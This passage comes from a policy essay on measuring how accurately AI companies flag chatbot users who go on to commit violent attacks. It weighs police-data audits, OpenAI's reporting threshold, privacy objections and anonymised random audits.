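A less selective test would start with violent attackers rather than flagged accounts. Police could give companies the names of everyone charged with a certain kind of attack in a year, and the companies could report how many had accounts and how many of those they had flagged beforehand. If eight attackers had accounts and the companies had flagged three of them, the estimated sensitivity would be 38%, with an interval from about 9% to 76%. Several years of data would narrow the interval. The method would still miss attacks that police prevented and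 second accounts under false names, but it would not depend on which users the companies chose to investigate.

### Objections to wider auditing and reporting

OpenAI has defended its high threshold by saying that unannounced police visits can distress users and their families, and that reporting raises privacy concerns. In the audit example, sending police to every flagged user would mean visiting 1,800 people whom the company's reviewers had cleared. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted by the Straits Times, warned against AI companies becoming "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement".

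Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, called the failure to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter "a missed opportunity". She acknowledged that protecting privacy is difficult but thought there should be a better way to reduce credible threats. Canada's AI minister questioned whether voluntary company standards are enough, and the government may set rules on when companies must report users. A legal rule could make decisions more consistent, but the government would still need evidence about how many harmless people each reporting threshold affects.

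The privacy objection is particularly strong against random audits, because the company has no reason to suspect the people whose conversations it reads. In the example, reviewers would read the private conversations of 9,999 harmless users to find one misuser. But an auditor who wants only an error rate doesn't have to accuse anyone, and can read conversations without names, publish totals and delete the sample. Software could screen the sample first so that people read less, but it might miss the same misusers as the original predictor. The audit would then overestimate the predictor's sensitivity.

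Anonymity has a limit, since an auditor who finds a credible plan to kill someone can hardly ignore it. The company should therefore set a narrow emergency rule before the audit begins and have an independent person hold the key that links conversations to names. Users also need to know about the audit, but some misusers would then move to another service, and the audit would measure misuse only among those who stayed.
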